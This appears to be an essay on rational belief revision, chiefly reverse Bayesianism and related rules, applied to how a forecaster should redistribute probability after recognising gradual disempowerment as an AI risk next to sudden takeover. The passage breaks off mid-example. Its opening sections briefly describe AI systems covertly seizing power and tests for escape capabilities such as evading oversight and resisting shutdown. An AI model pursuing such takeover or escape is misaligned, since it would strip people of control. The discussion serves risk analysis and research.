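# How recognizing gradual disempowerment should change the probabilities of AI risk scenarios

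## Gradual disempowerment as a newly recognized risk

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI systems replace them in work and decisions that used to need a human. The name dates from January 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argued that even incremental progress in AI, without coordinated power-seeking, carries a substantial risk of this outcome. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe dealt with a sudden takeover by AI systems. People who assigned probabilities to AI outcomes before 2025 therefore probably included takeover but left out the gradual path, or at least did not list it separately. Adding it means lowering at least one other probability, because the total must be 1. Researchers who study rational belief have not settled which probabilities should fall, or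 by how much.

### Two ways of losing control

In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize control from humans through coordinated or covert power-seeking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a historical parallel. The army overthrew President Salvador Allende only six months after his coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent, and he could do little to stop the military from defecting. In the AI version, a sufficiently autonomous system organizes the takeover remotely, with few outward signs, and may gain power too fast for anyone to prepare. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats accounts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and others, going back to 2008, as the conventional picture of AI catastrophe, and the gradual scenarios as a new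 class.

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human control that happens without a coup. Firms hand work to machines because the machines are more competitive, officials hand over decisions for much the same reason, and people turn to AI for art and company. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which no longer depends on its citizens' labour and so has little incentive to keep them represented. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts the accumulated dependence of gradual disempowerment with the single decisive incident of a takeover; with gradual disempowerment, it may well be impossible to say afterwards when humans lost control.

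Official documents have begun to include gradual disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside of anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which could describe a gradual process as well as a sudden takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, explicitly lists gradual, systemic change, in which AI accrues economic, cultural and governmental influence, as another route to loss of control.

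### Evidence and awareness

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A person's credences should obey the probability axioms, so her credences in mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover everything she considers possible must add up to 1. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives an example in which you are guessing the politics of a friend, Jan, and the only labels you have are liberal, centrist and conservative. You give them credences of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12.

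Then you learn for certain that Jan is not a conservative. Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for revising credences when you learn that a proposition you had already considered is true. Your new credence in any proposition is your old credence in that proposition *and* the evidence together, divided by your old credence in the evidence. Your old credence in "not a conservative" was 5/12 (3/12 for liberal plus 2/12 for centrist). So your credence in liberal becomes 3/12 divided by 5/12, which is 3/5, centrist becomes 2/5, and conservative drops to 0. Liberal is still one and a half times as likely as centrist.

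Suppose instead that you learn nothing about Jan, but you acquire the concept *leftist* and realize that Jan might be one. This is awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility you had not considered before, as distinct from learning that it is true. Pettigrew asks what your credences in the four labels should now be, and he puts a question mark under each, including the three that already had numbers.

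Conditionalization cannot fill in the question marks. It moves credence among propositions that already have some, and "Jan is a leftist" has no credence at all, not even 0. There is also no evidence to conditionalize on, since acquiring a concept doesn't teach you a fact about Jan. Treating the missing credence as 0 would make matters worse, because a proposition with credence 0 stays at 0 whatever evidence you conditionalize on. Even if Jan showed you her membership card for a leftist party, you would have to remain certain that she is not a leftist. And since your credences in liberal, centrist and conservative already add up to 1, any credence you give to "leftist" has to come out of theirs, and conditionalization has no rule for taking it.

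Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, say that ordinary learning constrains the probabilities over a given space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth revises the space itself. Like Pettigrew, they distinguish two forms of awareness growth. In an expansion, the new possibility is incompatible with everything on the old list, as "leftist" is with Jan's other three labels. In a refinement, an old possibility splits into finer ones, as when "on the left" divides into left-libertarian and left-authoritarian.

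The word *awareness* has a broad sense in this literature. In Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further, so she can be unaware of something she has heard of. Their historical example is the greenhouse effect. Scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could change the climate, but nobody considered the effect when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, and the danger became widely known only in the 1970s. Gradual disempowerment can be new in the same way, even though other writers had sketched parts of it before 2025. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) still presented it as news in October 2026.

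The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Under this rule, the ratios between someone's credences in the old possibilities stay the same when they become aware of a new one. Supporters and critics have tested it on examples involving politics, cinema programmes, rented flats and special relativity. Searches in early December 2026 found no published work that applies it to gradual disempowerment, so anyone applying it there has to draw on separate literatures on the two topics.

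### The question in numbers

Suppose a forecaster considered three outcomes before 2025. She gave a probability of 0.20 to sudden takeover (S), 0.05 to human misuse of AI, including power grabs by people (M), and 0.75 to no AI catastrophe (N). These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. She then reads about gradual disempowerment (G), decides that it is incompatible with the other three, and gives it 0.10. She now has to decide which of S, M and N to take the 0.10 from.

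She might use proportional shrinkage, multiplying every old credence by 0.9. This frees 0.10 for the fourth possibility and keeps the relative likelihoods of the first three the same. This is how people usually read reverse Bayesianism. The rationale is that merely noticing a fourth possibility gives her no reason to favour one of the first three over another.

Alternatively, she might use targeted transfer, which lowers sudden takeover from 0.20 to 0.10, gives the difference to G, and leaves M and N unchanged. The reasoning is that her old 0.20 partly reflected a belief that AI would end up in charge somehow, and takeover was the only way she could think of. Now that she knows of a second way, the 0.20 should be split between the two.

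| | Before | Proportional shrinkage | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (S) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Human misuse (M) | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| No AI catastrophe (N) | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Gradual disempowerment (G) | no credence | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total risk (S, M and G) | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Takeover's share of total risk | 80% | 55% | 40% |

The two columns differ in *source share*, the fraction of the new possibility's credence that comes from a given old outcome. Under targeted transfer, the source share of S is 100 percent. Under proportional shrinkage, the source shares equal the old credences: 20 percent from S, 5 percent from M and 75 percent from N. So under this rule, three quarters of the probability she gives to a slow catastrophe comes from her earlier confidence that there would be no catastrophe. Total risk increases only by the amount she takes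 from N, so it rises to 0.325 under proportional shrinkage and stays at 0.25 under targeted transfer. She could also choose a split in between, such as taking half from S and half from N. Total risk would then be 0.30, and takeover would make up half of it.

Two of her assumptions are open to dispute, the first being the size of G. The 0.10 is invented, like her other figures, though real people do give similar ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant cited gradual disempowerment and value lock-in (values becoming fixed for good) to justify a 10 percent "catastrophic tail" under business as usual, and 5 percent with pragmatic mitigations. Jedlička would presumably go lower. He thinks the gradual scenarios are less probable because they leave out conflict, collective resistance and other negative feedback that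 would slow the process. This is a serious objection to the size of G, but if G is above zero, one still has to decide where its credence should come from.

The other assumption is that G excludes S and M. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, grants that humans could be disempowered without any AI explicitly seeking power, but finds the story most convincing when it either relies on misaligned AI or ends with power concentrated among a few humans. If that is right, the old categories already included part of G. Some of her awareness growth would then be refinement rather than expansion, and she would have a clear reason to take at least that part of the 0.10 from S or M.

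The choice affects what she tells other people. Insiders often compress their view of AI risk into a single number, p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. If our forecaster uses targeted transfer, her p(doom) is 25 percent before and after, and a listener would never know that half of her credence in takeover had gone elsewhere. If she uses proportional shrinkage she announces 32.5 percent, and the listener may well take this as a reaction to some alarming development in AI, when all she has done is lengthen her list. (The figures assume that she counts gradual disempowerment as doom. Axios notes that some speakers mean literal human extinction, and a speaker of that kind might leave most of G out.)

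It also affects what she thinks is worth working on. Much of the testing described in the Singapore Consensus looks for capabilities an AI system would need to escape control, such as evading oversight, replicating itself or resisting shutdown. These tests are mainly informative about takeover. For gradual disempowerment, the Consensus recommends studying the dynamics and having informed discussions about how people can keep meaningful control of their institutions. This work needs economists and political scientists at least as much as engineers. Funding need not be proportional to risk, since money may buy more safety in one place than in another. Still, a funder who believes takeover makes up 80 percent of the danger will probably hire different people from one who believes it makes up 40 percent.

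## What reverse Bayesianism prescribes, and what it leaves open

Proportional shrinkage, the first of the forecaster's two options, comes from an economic model of choice. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper later published in the *American Economic Review* (2013), Karni and Vierø (2010) ask how a person's choices should be consistent before and after she discovers something she had never conceived of. They derive their rule about credences from assumptions about preferences, so the case for the rule is about as strong as the case for those assumptions.

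### Acts, consequences and states

The model starts with a finite set of acts a person could perform and a finite set of consequences those acts could have. A *state* assigns one consequence to each act, so knowing the state would settle everything she is unsure about. Two acts and two consequences give four states. She has a credence in each state, which may be 0 if she thinks the state is impossible.

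Suppose the forecaster is comparing two acts, staying on the present course and slowing AI development, and each could end in sudden takeover (S), human misuse (M) or no AI catastrophe (N). A state specifies how each act would end, so there are nine states. In one, the present course ends in S and slowing down ends in N. When she adds gradual disempowerment (G) to the consequences, there are sixteen states, the original nine plus seven in which at least one act leads to G.

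Discovering a consequence is only one way for awareness to grow in this model. Karni and Vierø's example of a new consequence is syphilis, which Europeans could not have listed among the risks of sex before the voyages to the New World. A person can also discover a new act, which splits every old state because each must now include what the new act would lead to. Or she can discover a link between an act and a consequence she already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but gave no credence to a connection.

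In the yellow fever case, the list of states stays the same length, but states that had a credence of 0 get a positive one, which conditionalization cannot do. The same applies to someone who had come across something like gradual disempowerment before 2025 and ruled it out completely. Under the model, she shrinks her other credences in proportion, just like someone who had never heard of it.

### From bets to ratios

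Karni and Vierø assume that a person maximizes expected utility for any fixed list of states. They then add axioms that connect her preferences before a discovery to her preferences after it.

One of these axioms, *invariant risk preferences*, concerns lotteries with known chances. If she prefers a certain £40 to a coin toss for £100, she will still prefer it after reading about gradual disempowerment. Her attitude to risk, and the utilities she assigns to the old consequences, do not change with her awareness. The 2013 abstract emphasizes this axiom, but Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø leave it out of their 2020 sequel, *Reverse Bayesianism*. They credit Dominiak and Tserenjigmid with showing that it is redundant given the other axioms.

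The ratio rule depends on the other linking axiom, *awareness consistency*. If two bets differ only in what they pay in the old states, the axiom requires her to rank them as she did before the discovery.

Here is how that produces a rule about credences. To keep things simple, let there be only one act, the present course, so that the states are just the outcomes S, M and N. Ticket A pays £15 if there is a sudden takeover, and ticket B pays £4 if there is no AI catastrophe. (Nobody would be in a position to collect on ticket A, but the model needs only her preferences.) If she cares about expected winnings, ticket A is worth 0.20 × £15 = £3 to her and ticket B is worth 0.75 × £4 = £3, so she is indifferent. Now she becomes aware of G, in which both tickets pay nothing. By awareness consistency she must still be indifferent, which means that 15 times her new credence in S equals 4 times her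 new credence in N. The ratio between the two is therefore 4 to 15, exactly as it was with 0.20 and 0.75. The same reasoning works for any pair of old states. Steele and Stefánsson write the resulting rule as

P(A)/P(B) = P+(A)/P+(B)

where P stands for the old credences, P+ for the new ones, and A and B for any two old possibilities that exclude each other and had positive credence. They limit it to simple propositions without a "not" in them. Otherwise it would cover A and not-A, whose credences add up to 1 both before and after, and neither could ever change.

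Targeted transfer violates awareness consistency. After lowering S to 0.10, the forecaster values ticket A at £1.50 and ticket B still at £3, so she would pay to swap A for B, although neither ticket pays anything in the outcome she has just discovered. Karni and Vierø note that their axiom resembles Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which a preference between two acts should not depend on states where both have the same result. That principle is plausible while the list of states is fixed. Applying it to a longer list assumes that the old states still mean to her what they meant before, which a defender of targeted transfer denies.

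Karni and colleagues loosened the axiom to allow for discoveries that refute an old possibility. Suppose an injured athlete thinks a painkiller gives him a 50 percent chance of competing next month, then learns that it is so addictive that he would need rehabilitation and might never compete again. He has gained a possibility (never competing) and lost one (taking the drug and competing next month). In the revised version, the probability of the lost state drops to 0, and the ratio rule applies only to the remaining states. A discovery can therefore eliminate an old outcome or shrink it in proportion to the others, but it cannot shrink one outcome more than the others without eliminating it. The forecaster who cuts the probability of takeover by half and leaves the rest alone still breaks the rule.

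### Bradley's version and Awareness Rigidity

The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a more general version in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, explains it with eight possibilities for tomorrow's weather, which might be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold.

Suppose you then realize that it might or might not be humid. This is refinement, and in Bradley's version your old credences stay the same. If you gave 0.2 to cold and cloudy, you still give it 0.2, now divided somehow between humid and not humid. For Bradley, learning that your categories were coarse is no reason to change your credences in them. Suppose instead you realize that it might be misty, which excludes the other four kinds of weather. This is expansion, and only the ratios between the old credences stay the same. If you gave 0.4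 to rainy and cold and 0.1 to snowy and cold, both may fall, but rainy and cold must remain four times as likely. Keeping the ratios is enough to cover both cases. After a refinement, the old possibilities are still exhaustive, so their credences still add up to 1 and can keep their ratios only by keeping their values.

The forecaster's update therefore depends on how her old list is described. If G lies outside everything on it, she keeps the ratios between the old probabilities, and they shrink proportionally. If the 0.20 stood for "AI ends up in charge", then G and sudden takeover are two ways for that to happen, and under Bradley's version she keeps the 0.20 and splits it between them, which is targeted transfer. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes two separate stages, in which a person first revises her set of possibilities and then extends her beliefs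 to it. He calls reverse Bayesianism a partial proposal and argues that a theory of the first stage has to come before any rule for the second.

Steele and Stefánsson looked for a more basic principle behind the ratio rule, and formulated one they call *Awareness Rigidity*:

P+(A | T\*) = P(A)

T\* is the proposition on the new list that covers exactly what the old list covered, which for the forecaster is "S or M or N". Under proportional shrinkage she gives T\* a credence of 0.90 and S a credence of 0.18, so her credence in S given T\* is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20, the same as before. The method is called "reverse" because ordinary conditionalization would return her credences in S, M and N to 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 if she later learned that gradual disempowerment was impossible.

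In a refinement, T\* covers everything, so Awareness Rigidity keeps the old credences. In an expansion, it is a little weaker than the ratio rule. Suppose, in a second invented example, that the forecaster also had a credence of 0.8 that most adults will have paid work in 2060, and 0.2 that most will not. Gradual disempowerment goes together with people losing their jobs, so conditional on G, her credences in these are 0.1 and 0.9. Her overall credences are now 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 and 0.27. Their ratio has dropped from 4 to about 2.7, which violates the ratio rule. She still satisfies Awareness Rigidity, because her credences within the old list are still 0.8 and 0.2. It would be odd to call her irrational for violating the ratio rule here. Steele and Stefánsson reject Awareness Rigidity for refinements, using the same sort of counterexample they use against the ratio rule, and leave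 open whether a rational person could violate it in an expansion.

### Three ways to make room

Write g for the credence that the forecaster gives to G, and s(i) for the source share of an old outcome i. The source shares add up to 1. Her new credence in each old outcome is

P+(i) = P(i) − g·s(i)

and her total risk rises by g·s(N). Reverse Bayesianism fixes all the source shares at once: it multiplies every old credence by 1 − g, so s(i) = P(i).

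With g at 0.10, the table adds a third option to the forecaster's original two, which is to take the whole 0.10 from N. It would suit someone who thinks she had been counting every future without a coup as "no AI catastrophe".

| | Proportional shrinkage | Targeted transfer | Transfer from N alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source shares of S, M and N | 0.20, 0.05, 0.75 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sudden takeover (S) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
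| Human misuse (M) | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No AI catastrophe (N) | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gradual disempowerment (G) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total risk (S, M and G) | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Credence in S if she later rules out G | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The last row applies Awareness Rigidity again, testing where each method leaves her if the new scenario turns out to be impossible. Under targeted transfer, she hears about a slow route to disempowerment, learns that it is impossible, and ends up about half as worried about sudden takeover as she was at the start. That drop is hard to justify if S always meant only sudden takeover, but it may have corrected a mistake if her old 0.20 was inflated by a worry she couldn't yet name.

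Proportional shrinkage gives a result much closer to transfer from N alone than to targeted transfer, because she started out optimistic. The rule raises total risk by g times the old credence in N, so for a pessimist who had given N only 0.20, the total would rise by 0.02 instead of 0.075.

Targeted transfer also limits how much credence she can give the new possibility. No credence can fall below 0, so g can be at most 0.20, her old credence in S. At that limit she would be certain that AI will never seize power suddenly, just from having read about another way of losing control. Targeted transfer satisfies the revised rule of Karni and colleagues only at this limit, where S has been eliminated and the remaining old possibilities, M and N, are still in the ratio of 1 to 15. Taking half of g from S and half from N raises the limit to 0.40, and taking everything from N raises it to 0.75.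 Proportional shrinkage works for any g below 1.

### How much credence to give the new possibility

The ratio rule does not help her choose g. Karni and Vierø say so in their closing remarks, but argue that this is less of a weakness than it appears, because conditionalization also takes prior credences as given. In their model, a person has to settle on a credence in the new possibility, and the credences in all the old possibilities then follow.

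The comparison is fair, though it won't be much comfort to someone whose job is to announce a total. These are the forecaster's totals for values of g from 0.02 to 0.20:

| Credence in G | Proportional shrinkage | Targeted transfer | Transfer from N alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.265 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

At the bottom of the range for g, the choice of method hardly matters because the three totals are within 0.02 of each other. Across the whole range, the total under proportional shrinkage changes by 0.135, which is more than the 0.075 difference between proportional shrinkage and targeted transfer when g is 0.10. Two people could therefore start from identical credences, both follow reverse Bayesianism exactly, and reach totals of 26.5 percent and 40 percent. Under targeted transfer, the total stays at 0.25 whatever probability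 she gives G, but her probability of takeover could be anywhere from 0.18 down to 0.

*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) narrows part of what the rule leaves open by assuming that the results of different acts are statistically independent, like the payouts of separate slot machines. Suppose the forecaster thinks that the present course has a 0.10 chance of ending in gradual disempowerment and that slowing AI development has a 0.04 chance. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance that both would end that way is then 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004. The old states, in which neither does, keep 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4 percent of their former credence. She can work out every other new state by the same kind of multiplication. For instance, the state in which the present course ends in gradual disempowerment and slowing down ends well gets 0.10 × 0.96 times her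 old credence that slowing down ends well.

The simpler table above therefore needs more than the ratio rule. The rule preserves ratios between old *states*, and each state specifies an outcome for both acts. "The present course ends in takeover" is an event made up of several states, and it now includes a new one, in which slowing down would have ended in G. Without a further assumption, that state could take enough credence to change the ratio between takeover and no catastrophe on the present course. With act independence, the probability of every old outcome of the present course shrinks by the same factor, 0.90, and proportional shrinkage holds for the outcomes of each act taken separately.

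Chakravarty and colleagues think the plausibility of act independence depends on the acts. Whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has nothing to do with whether imported liquefied gas explodes. But whether someone catches HIV from a shared needle is related to whether she would catch it from unprotected sex, since both depend on how common the virus is. Two policies on AI look more like the HIV case. They would act on the same institutions and the same labour market, and if people hand over decisions whenever machines are cheaper, slowing development may only delay the handover. If slowing down leads to gradual disempowerment only in worlds where the present course does too, the chance that both policies lead to it is 0.04, ten times the figure under independence. Chakravarty and colleagues find that in cases like this a person generally has to supply a joint probability and a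 correlation as well. With or without independence, they take the 0.10 and the 0.04 as given, assuming that she learns these numbers along with the discovery, but someone who reads about gradual disempowerment doesn't learn them that way.

### What the arguments for conditionalization support

Someone who is unsure about awareness consistency will want another reason to keep the ratios fixed. Pettigrew looked for one among the arguments for conditionalization. He took six that support conditionalization when a person gains evidence and applied them to a person who gains awareness instead. The arguments then supported different norms. Some led to *Anything Goes*, which places no constraint on the new credences. Others led to a *Weak Reflection Principle*, and a third group led, in some cases, to *Conservatism*, under which a person keeps her old credence in every old proposition.

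Two arguments about how to plan for evidence rule out no response to a new idea, which leaves Anything Goes. Peter Brown argued in 1976 that a person should plan to respond to evidence in whatever way she expects, given her present credences, to lead to the best decisions, and he proved that this plan is to conditionalize. To work out what a plan is worth, she has to know which evidence she would receive in each possible world, since that determines what she would then believe and choose there. The possible worlds the forecaster considered before do not specify whether she will ever come across the idea of gradual disempowerment, so she cannot calculate the value of any plan for it. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's version, which measures how good the credences themselves are instead of the decisions they lead to, fails for the same reason.

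One could repair the argument, so that it leads to Conservatism, by extending her old credences on her behalf to cover the ways her awareness might grow. Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, because it assumes that we may judge her new credences only from a perspective continuous with her old ones.

The Weak Reflection Principle, which goes back to an argument by David Lewis, requires a person's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences she might come to have. Otherwise, someone could offer her bets now and later that she would accept but that together would lose her money whatever happened. The principle applies to awareness growth without being extended, but it permits very strange behaviour. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be on the left and on the right. You plan to lower "left" to 5/12 if you ever learn to divide the left into socialists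 and communists, and to lower "right" to 5/12 if you ever learn to divide the right into social and fiscal conservatives. You have no good reason for either change, but the principle allows both because your possible credences in "left", 5/12 and 7/12, average to one half.

The principle is even less useful in an expansion. Once the forecaster gives 0.10 to G, her credences in the old outcomes add up to 0.90. An average of lists that each add up to 1 or less can add up to 1 only if every list that falls short gets zero weight. She can satisfy the principle by giving her new list zero weight, but then the principle doesn't constrain what that list contains.

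The arguments for Conservatism do not rely on planning. In J. Dmitri Gallow's version, the new credences should be those with the best expected performance, calculated from the old credences and ignoring any worlds that new evidence has ruled out. When a category merely splits, there is no new evidence to rule out any world, and the old credences always have the best expected performance on the old categories. So they should not change, as in Bradley's treatment of refinement. In an expansion, the old credences did not cover all the possibilities, so no proper expectation can be calculated, and Pettigrew returns to Anything Goes. An argument of the same form about practical decisions gives the same two results.

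None of the six, then, gives the forecaster proportional shrinkage if gradual disempowerment really is a new outcome. Pettigrew does give a reason why she cannot keep all her old credences. Under those credences, she should be willing to pay £20 for a bet that returns £100 if there is a sudden takeover, £5 for the same bet on misuse and £75 for the same bet on no catastrophe. The three bets cost £100 together. If one of those outcomes happens, she gets her £100 back, and if gradual disempowerment happens, she loses it all, so she can lose money but cannot make any. Lowering any one of the three credences avoids this, and the bets give her no reason to lower one rather than another.

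Even Conservatism applies to her only as long as she still trusts her old credences. Pettigrew starts from the view that evidence usually permits more than one reasonable set of credences. (Anyone who thinks it permits exactly one can skip the problem and ask what the evidence supports now.) If several sets were reasonable, hers had authority for her only because they were the ones she saw the world through, and a new possibility can make her stop seeing it that way. He thinks this typically happens when she realizes that she would have started from different credences had she known of the possibility at the outset. Usually only some of her credences are affected. Learning that there are leftists may upset your credences about Jan's politics, but it won't affect what you believe about the number of white rhinos. The forecaster keeps her ratios if she would still have made takeover four times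 as probable as misuse, and a little over a quarter as probable as no catastrophe, had gradual disempowerment been on her list from the start.

This account makes it hard to show that anyone has made a mistake, and Pettigrew considers an objection along those lines. Suppose a person lowers her credence in sudden takeover from 0.20 to 0.10 without new evidence. Score each credence by its squared distance from the truth (1 if takeover happens, 0 if not), so that lower is better. If takeover happens, her two credences score 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45, whereas holding 0.15 both times would have scored 1.445. If it doesn't, she scores 0.05 and the steady 0.15 scores 0.045. Holding 0.15 does better either way, which makes it look irrational to change one's mind without evidence. Pettigrew replies that by the time the person reconsiders, it is too late for her to have held 0.15 throughout. She can only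 stay at 0.20 or move, and neither is sure to do better. The objection also would not favour reverse Bayesianism, because proportional shrinkage lowers the credence in takeover from 0.20 to 0.18 without evidence, and a steady 0.19 would beat that in the same way.

### Doubt about the old credences

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that someone with even slight doubt about her old credences can appear to break the rule while applying it at every step. In his example, which is a refinement, she considers whether a proposition p is true and has two candidate sets of credences. She is 90 percent confident in the set that gives p and not-p a half each, and 10 percent confident in the set that gives p two thirds. Following a decision theory by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, Schipper assumes that she acts on whichever set she is most confident in, so her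 credence in p is one half.

Now she becomes aware of another proposition, q, which splits each old possibility in two. The ratio rule does not settle how to divide p between "p and q" and "p and not q", so each candidate set can have many successors that obey the rule. Suppose the even set has ten, and she spreads her 90 percent evenly over them, at 9 percent each. Suppose the uneven set has just one, which gets the full 10 percent and gives 3/6 to "p and q" and 1/6 to each of the other three combinations. (These figures come from the preliminary draft's first diagram and put p at 2/3. The ones the draft prints at this step would put it at 3/4.) She is now most confident in the successor of the uneven set, and her credence in p jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. An observer would conclude that she had abandoned reverse Bayesianism, although every successor obeys it, and so does her confidence, which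 is still split 90 to 10 between the two families. The example also works if she starts with 99 percent confidence in the even set and it has a hundred successors, because each gets 0.99 percent and the uneven set's single successor gets 1 percent.

The jump in her credence in p depends on her acting on a single favourite. If she averaged over all the candidates, her credence would be about 0.517 both before and after. Schipper acknowledges that choosing a favourite gives his procedure a non-Bayesian flavour.

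In an expansion, however, averaging does not always preserve the ratios. Suppose the forecaster's 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 were an average of two views to which she gave equal weight. The calmer view assigned 0.10 to takeover, 0.05 to misuse and 0.85 to no catastrophe, and the more worried view assigned 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. She then learns of gradual disempowerment, which has a probability of 0.02 on the calmer view and 0.18 on the worried one, for an average of 0.10. Within each view she shrinks everything else in proportion, as the rule requires, and she still gives the two views equal weight. Her overall credences are now 0.172 for takeover, 0.045 for misuse and 0.683 for no catastrophe. If she had applied the rule directly to her averaged credences, 20 percent of the new credence would have come from takeover and her total risk would be 0.325. Instead, 28 percent came from takeover and her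 total risk is 0.317. The ratio between takeover and no catastrophe has changed, though she added nothing to the rule except the belief that people who were right to fear a sudden takeover would also be right to fear a gradual one.

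## Thought experiments that test the rule

Steele and Stefánsson argue against reverse Bayesianism with three stories. In each, a sensible person becomes aware of something new, changes how likely she thinks one old possibility is relative to another, and doesn't seem to have made a mistake.

### When the discovery is evidence

Your partner tells you she has to work late, and that evening you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair, and are not just warm friends or acquaintances. Then another friend points out that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Now an affair seems less likely relative to a warm friendship.

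Suppose your credences are 0.6 for an affair, 0.3 for a warm friendship and 0.1 for an acquaintance. You then think of a possible party and give it a credence of 0.5. If there is no party, you would keep your old credences, and if there is one, you would change them to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Your overall credences are now 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. An affair used to be twice as likely as a warm friendship, and now it is less than two thirds as likely. Under reverse Bayesianism, the ratio would stay at 2 to 1, even though the new idea explains the behaviour that made you suspicious.

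The example from physics is special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, but they had never considered Einstein's theory. Once they did, their relative confidence in the two answers changed. This is less convincing than the party example, because Steele and Stefánsson attribute the change to the physicists' "awareness and subsequent acceptance" of the theory. Accepting a theory is more than becoming aware of it, so a defender of the ratio rule can say the acceptance caused the whole change.

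The remaining story is an example of refinement. Your local cinema is showing a foreign film tonight, which could be French or German and a thriller or a comedy. Because your French and German are poor, it occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You know the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. If your probability of a thriller was 0.5, and you now think there is a 0.8 chance that the language is easy, with a 0.7 chance of a thriller if it is and 0.3 if it isn't, your probability of a thriller rises to 0.62. Bradley's version of the rule would keep it at 0.5.

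In all three stories, someone becomes aware of something that she takes to be evidence about how two old possibilities compare, and she responds as she would to any other evidence. A defender of the rule could object that she has merely found a flaw in her old credences. On this view, you overrated your evidence for the affair, and you had evidence for a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson accept this description but point out that you found the flaw by becoming more aware. In the cinema, you knew about the owner but hadn't thought that a film's language could make it easy or difficult. They also see no reason why someone who finds a flaw in her old credences should have to preserve their ratios.

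Another defence is that the propositions have changed, so that "they are having an affair" no longer means what it meant before you thought of the party. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc. Mahtani adds that if every growth in awareness produced an entirely new set of propositions, the ratio rule would have nothing to apply to.

Economists have noticed the same effect. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) describes a card player who thinks his opponent is probably irrational because her moves make no sense under the rules. He then discovers that the game has two variants. He learns nothing about the rules of either, but now thinks it much more likely that she is playing well by the rules she has in mind. Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) describes a mathematician who becomes aware of the Riemann hypothesis and, without learning anything else, may change his methods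 of proof and his beliefs about what is true.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that ratios should stay fixed only when the discovery is *evidentially irrelevant* to the comparison. Let X stand for "at least one of the newly discovered propositions is true". The discovery is irrelevant to A versus B if either

P+(A | X) = P+(B | X) = 0

or

P+(A | X)/P+(B | X) = P(A)/P(B)

So X must either exclude both A and B, or be compatible with both and leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. The party does neither, because if there is a party, an affair is one eighth as likely as a warm friendship, whereas the old ratio was 2 to 1. The definition covers only pure expansions and pure refinements. A discovery can lower both credences and still pass the test if it lowers them in proportion.

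In their book, Steele and Stefánsson add a second condition, that Awareness Rigidity holds for A and B. This means that the person's credences in A and B, given that something on the old list is true, are the same as before. The ratio rule then follows by arithmetic. Her new credence in A is a weighted average of her credence in A given the old list and her credence in A given X, and the weights are the same for B. If her credences in A and B are in the old ratio both given the old list and given X, the averages are too. Because the conclusion follows logically from the conditions, Steele and Stefánsson present it as a description of when ratios stay fixed, and no longer as a norm.

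The forecaster's comparison between sudden takeover (S) and no AI catastrophe (N) passes the irrelevance test because gradual disempowerment (G) excludes both. Objections like the surprise party therefore don't affect her main ratio, and her comparison depends entirely on the rigidity condition. Mahtani describes one case where a condition of this kind fails and another, identical in form, where it holds.

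### Bob's flat and the ten-pence coin

In Mahtani's first case, The Other Tenant, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. One morning you hear singing from the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord (LANDLORD) and 0.5 that it is Bob (BOB). As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so your credence that the singer is a tenant (TENANT) is also 0.5. Then you realize that there might be another tenant, who might be the one singing (OTHER).

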